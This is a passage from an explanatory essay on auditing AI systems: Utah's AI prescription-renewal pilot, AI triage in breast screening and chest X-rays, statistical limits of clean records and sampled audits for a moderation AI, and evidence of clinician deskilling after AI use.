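Across all requests, then, the first doctor agreed with the AI about 85% of the time. If that doctor's view is the reference answer, about 25 requests in 100 needed a doctor's attention, and the AI picked out about three quarters of them. This hit rate matters more for safety than the 91%, because the quarter it missed would go straight to the pharmacy once prior review ends.

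When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and the 97% counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it. This could only raise the figure, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. If second doctors had reviewed every renewal and had also queried 9% of them, independently of the first, both doctors would have approved only 83%.

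A second opinion is worth seeking because doctors also disagree with each other. In slides for the state's medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This comparison would be useful if pairs of doctors had independently judged a random sample of requests. But the second opinions in the five-month results come only from cases that one doctor already had doubts about, so they can't establish that the agreement rates are equal.

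The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They were checking a recommendation the AI had already made, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone hid it from them. They also relied on the information the AI had gathered. A doctor might well notice a worrying answer, but would find it much harder to notice a question the AI should have asked and didn't.

### The objections and the state's replies

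On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It also argued that a renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the medicine still works, so patients who renew without these checks may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), described being told that the board had no say.

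The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce wrote that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI asks about side effects and interactions, and that later phases would begin only after earlier ones had proved consistently safe. It also invited the board to help review the data.

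This is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension if the doctors' reviews are careful. It is a weaker answer to the board's medical argument, which concerns what happens after doctors stop reviewing each renewal. The letter also did not define consistent safety.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board in June with a more specific criticism. It argued that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself show that the AI is safe to work alone. It said an evaluation should also test whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly refuses medicines, or does worse for some groups of patients. The College warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendations too much, and opposed any move to autonomous renewal without independently validated evidence.

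Some of the missing problems may be ones the AI lacks the information to detect. Nonalgorithmic quotes an article in JAMA Internal Medicine by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found no public sign that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Yet patients taking some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered this problem in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which weighed the benefits of health records against how little information doctors often have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that ordinary practice has the same weakness.

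According to its slides, the state has since strengthened the requirements on health records, clarified the terms on liability, removed one drug from the list, and added a third-party evaluation of the company's data. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that the office and the board had set up a joint working group.

### The position in autumn 2026

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic's summary of a KUER report published on 22 October ("Utah's AI prescription pilot mindset is more tech bro than doctor, critics say"). These are the fullest later figures, and they come from data that Doctronic gave the state and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained.

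That is at most 26% of requests, although the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The two percentages probably have different denominators. The 72% may leave out many people who gave up partway, failed the identity check or asked for a medicine that isn't on the list. A low completion rate isn't dangerous in itself, but it means the pilot has tested the AI on far fewer than 2,317 renewals.

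For 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern. If doctors reviewed about 600 renewals, that is 2.2%, and the true rate could reasonably be from 1.3% to 3.7%. These weren't necessarily serious errors. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the company had rated the risk from every disagreement so far as none, minor or minor-to-moderate.

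Doctronic also says that the pilot has had no adverse events. But as long as doctors approve every renewal in advance, they can stop a bad one before the patient gets the medicine. The absence of harm is therefore evidence about the AI and the doctors together, and only weak evidence about the AI alone. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's figures for the state.

Utah approved three more pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026). KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that one new pilot lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne, though doctors must still review every case. Choosing a treatment is a different task from continuing one, so the renewal results offer little support for letting an AI issue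 first prescriptions.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose the Utah doctors find no serious error in the first 250 renewals. If the AI's true rate of serious error is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest rate still plausible | Serious errors in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
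|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

After 250 cases without a serious error, the AI would start sending renewals straight to pharmacies, though its true rate of serious error could still be as high as one in 83. At that rate, it would make about 12 serious errors in the next 1,000 patients' renewals, and doctors would find them only after the pharmacy had the prescription. That might be acceptable if doctors reviewed the renewals within hours and the medicine was slow to do harm. If they checked only 10% of the second phase, as Fierce Healthcare describes, they would review about 100 cases, and even if they found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

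The final phase relies on a small monthly sample. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes serious errors in 0.3% of them, or three a month. A 10% sample has a 27% chance of including at least one of the three, and a 5% sample has a 14% chance. The errors could easily continue for several months before a reviewer saw the first one.

These limits also assume that the doctors would recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, 250 cases with no recorded errors are still consistent with a true rate of about 2.4%. The cases also have to resemble later ones. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return immediately to renew a second or third medicine, and three renewals for one patient provide less information than renewals for three patients.

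Spreading the cases over many medicines weakens the evidence further. With about 190 medicines, 250 patients average fewer than two per medicine, so the AI could mishandle one drug every time without anyone finding out. Counting by group, as Nonalgorithmic describes, works much better. The agreement sorts its drug list into at least nine classes. With 250 clean cases in each of nine classes, the upper limit on the overall rate would be about 0.13%, though the limit within any one class would still be 1.2%.

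Changing the AI can make the record out of date. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that doctors have found some of its referrals overcautious. A lower threshold for approval would help patients waiting for a routine medicine, but it would probably also approve more requests that need a doctor, and the clean cases from the cautious version would not show how many.

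A clean record also isn't enough to compare the AI with doctors. Doctors make mistakes in renewals too, and according to Doctronic's proposal, they often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If doctors made serious errors in 0.5% of renewals, an AI whose rate was shown to be at most 0.3% would be an improvement. To measure the doctors' error rate, the pilot would need to review a sample of ordinary renewals in the same way.

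### Removing a reader from breast screening

British breast screening normally has two specialists read each mammogram. In February 2025 the British government announced EDITH, a trial in which AI would do part of this work for nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. If the trial succeeds, a single specialist could read each mammogram with AI. A person would still look at every scan, as in the MASAI trial.

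An AI that reports normal scans by itself has much more autonomy, because nobody looks at the scans it clears. European rules have allowed this for some chest X-rays since 2022, when the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification for ChestLink, a program that reports X-rays with no abnormalities and leaves the rest to radiologists. Oxipit's plan for introducing ChestLink at a hospital has three stages. The program first analyses old X-rays to show how many it could report, then works under radiologists' supervision, and only then reports without supervision.

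In cancer screening, the supervised stage has to be long. If an AI clears the 5,000 least suspicious of 10,000 mammograms and one of those cleared shows a cancer, a random audit of 200 cleared scans has only a 4% chance of including it, and the auditor might miss it too. A better check is to count interval cancers, as the MASAI trial did, but that takes two or three years. By the rule of three, showing that the AI misses fewer than one cancer per 5,000 cleared scans would require 15,000 cleared scans with complete follow-up and no missed cancers.

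If AI removes half of the normal scans, human readers may miss fewer cancers in the rest, because cancer becomes about twice as common among those scans and people tend to miss fewer targets when targets are less rare.

### Designing an audit

The messaging service has the same problem. At a base rate of 1%, a random audit of 200 messages contains two threats on average, and about one audit in seven contains none. An audit of that size can't give a useful hit rate.

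Missed threats are the most important mistakes, and they are even rarer. In 10,000 reports, the AI passes 7,930 messages, including ten threats. An audit of 200 passed messages would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding at least one of those threats.

The service can find more missed threats by oversampling the messages most likely to be mistakes. Suppose that 930 of the passed messages scored only just below the AI's threshold, and that these include eight of the ten missed threats. An audit that takes 150 messages from this group and 50 from the other 7,000 would find about 1.3 missed threats on average, five times as many as a random audit of the same size. To estimate the total number of missed threats, the service then has to weight the results, counting each message sampled from the first group as about six and each one from the second as 140.

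Those 50 low-scoring messages will rarely contain a threat, but the service should keep them in the audit. If the AI is confidently wrong about some new kind of threat, it will give that threat a low score, and an audit of only borderline messages would miss it. Police reports and complaints from recipients can also reveal such cases.

Planted messages give a more precise hit rate. If the service adds 100 known threats to the AI's queue over several months and the AI catches 90, the margin of error is about 6 points. But planted messages cover only the kinds of threat the service already knows about, so it still needs to audit live messages.

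As in a shadow run, the moderators who carry out the audit shouldn't see the AI's verdict or know whether a message comes from the passed or the flagged pile. Suppose they would disagree with the AI on ten messages in 100 if they judged alone. If seeing its verdict persuades them to agree with it on five of those, measured agreement rises from 90% to 95%, although the AI hasn't improved.

Review before action makes it awkward to collect independent human verdicts, because the reviewer's job is to check the AI's answer. The service can get both review and independent verdicts by having the moderator record a verdict before seeing the AI's in a random share of cases. If two moderators do this separately for some of those cases, the service also learns how often moderators disagree with each other. The Utah pilot could do the same with its doctors, which would give it the baseline that the state's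 rules call for.

Automated checks can cover every case. Doctronic's plan, for example, includes a language model that reviews all patient conversations. But language models tend to make the same mistakes as each other, so that review may miss the errors that a human audit most needs to find.

### When the human baseline falls

An audit compares the AI with people, and people may get worse at a task once they hand it over. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that highlights suspicious growths, but continued to do some examinations without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction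 with those done without it in the three months after.

Before they began using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. After they had begun using it, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4%. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors were experienced, so beginners who had never learned to work alone can't explain the result.

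The study was observational, however, and something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the centres' colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Busier doctors may have had less time to look. The patients in the two periods were also different people, and the study had no comparison group of centres without AI. Even if the AI did cause the drop, doctors who expect its prompts may be paying less attention without having lost any skill, and that would be easier to reverse. The study is a good reason to measure the effect elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

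If the moderators get worse after two years of approving the AI's verdicts, the AI may appear to match or overtake them without getting any better, just as it might if they were tested while rushed. The service should keep the moderators' original scores and compare the AI with both those and their current scores.

The service should also keep sending moderators a random share of ordinary messages, perhaps one in ten, to judge without the AI's help. This keeps them in practice and provides a fresh baseline every month. It reduces the savings that made the AI attractive, but a service that has let its moderators go, or let their skills fade, can't return to human review when the AI fails.
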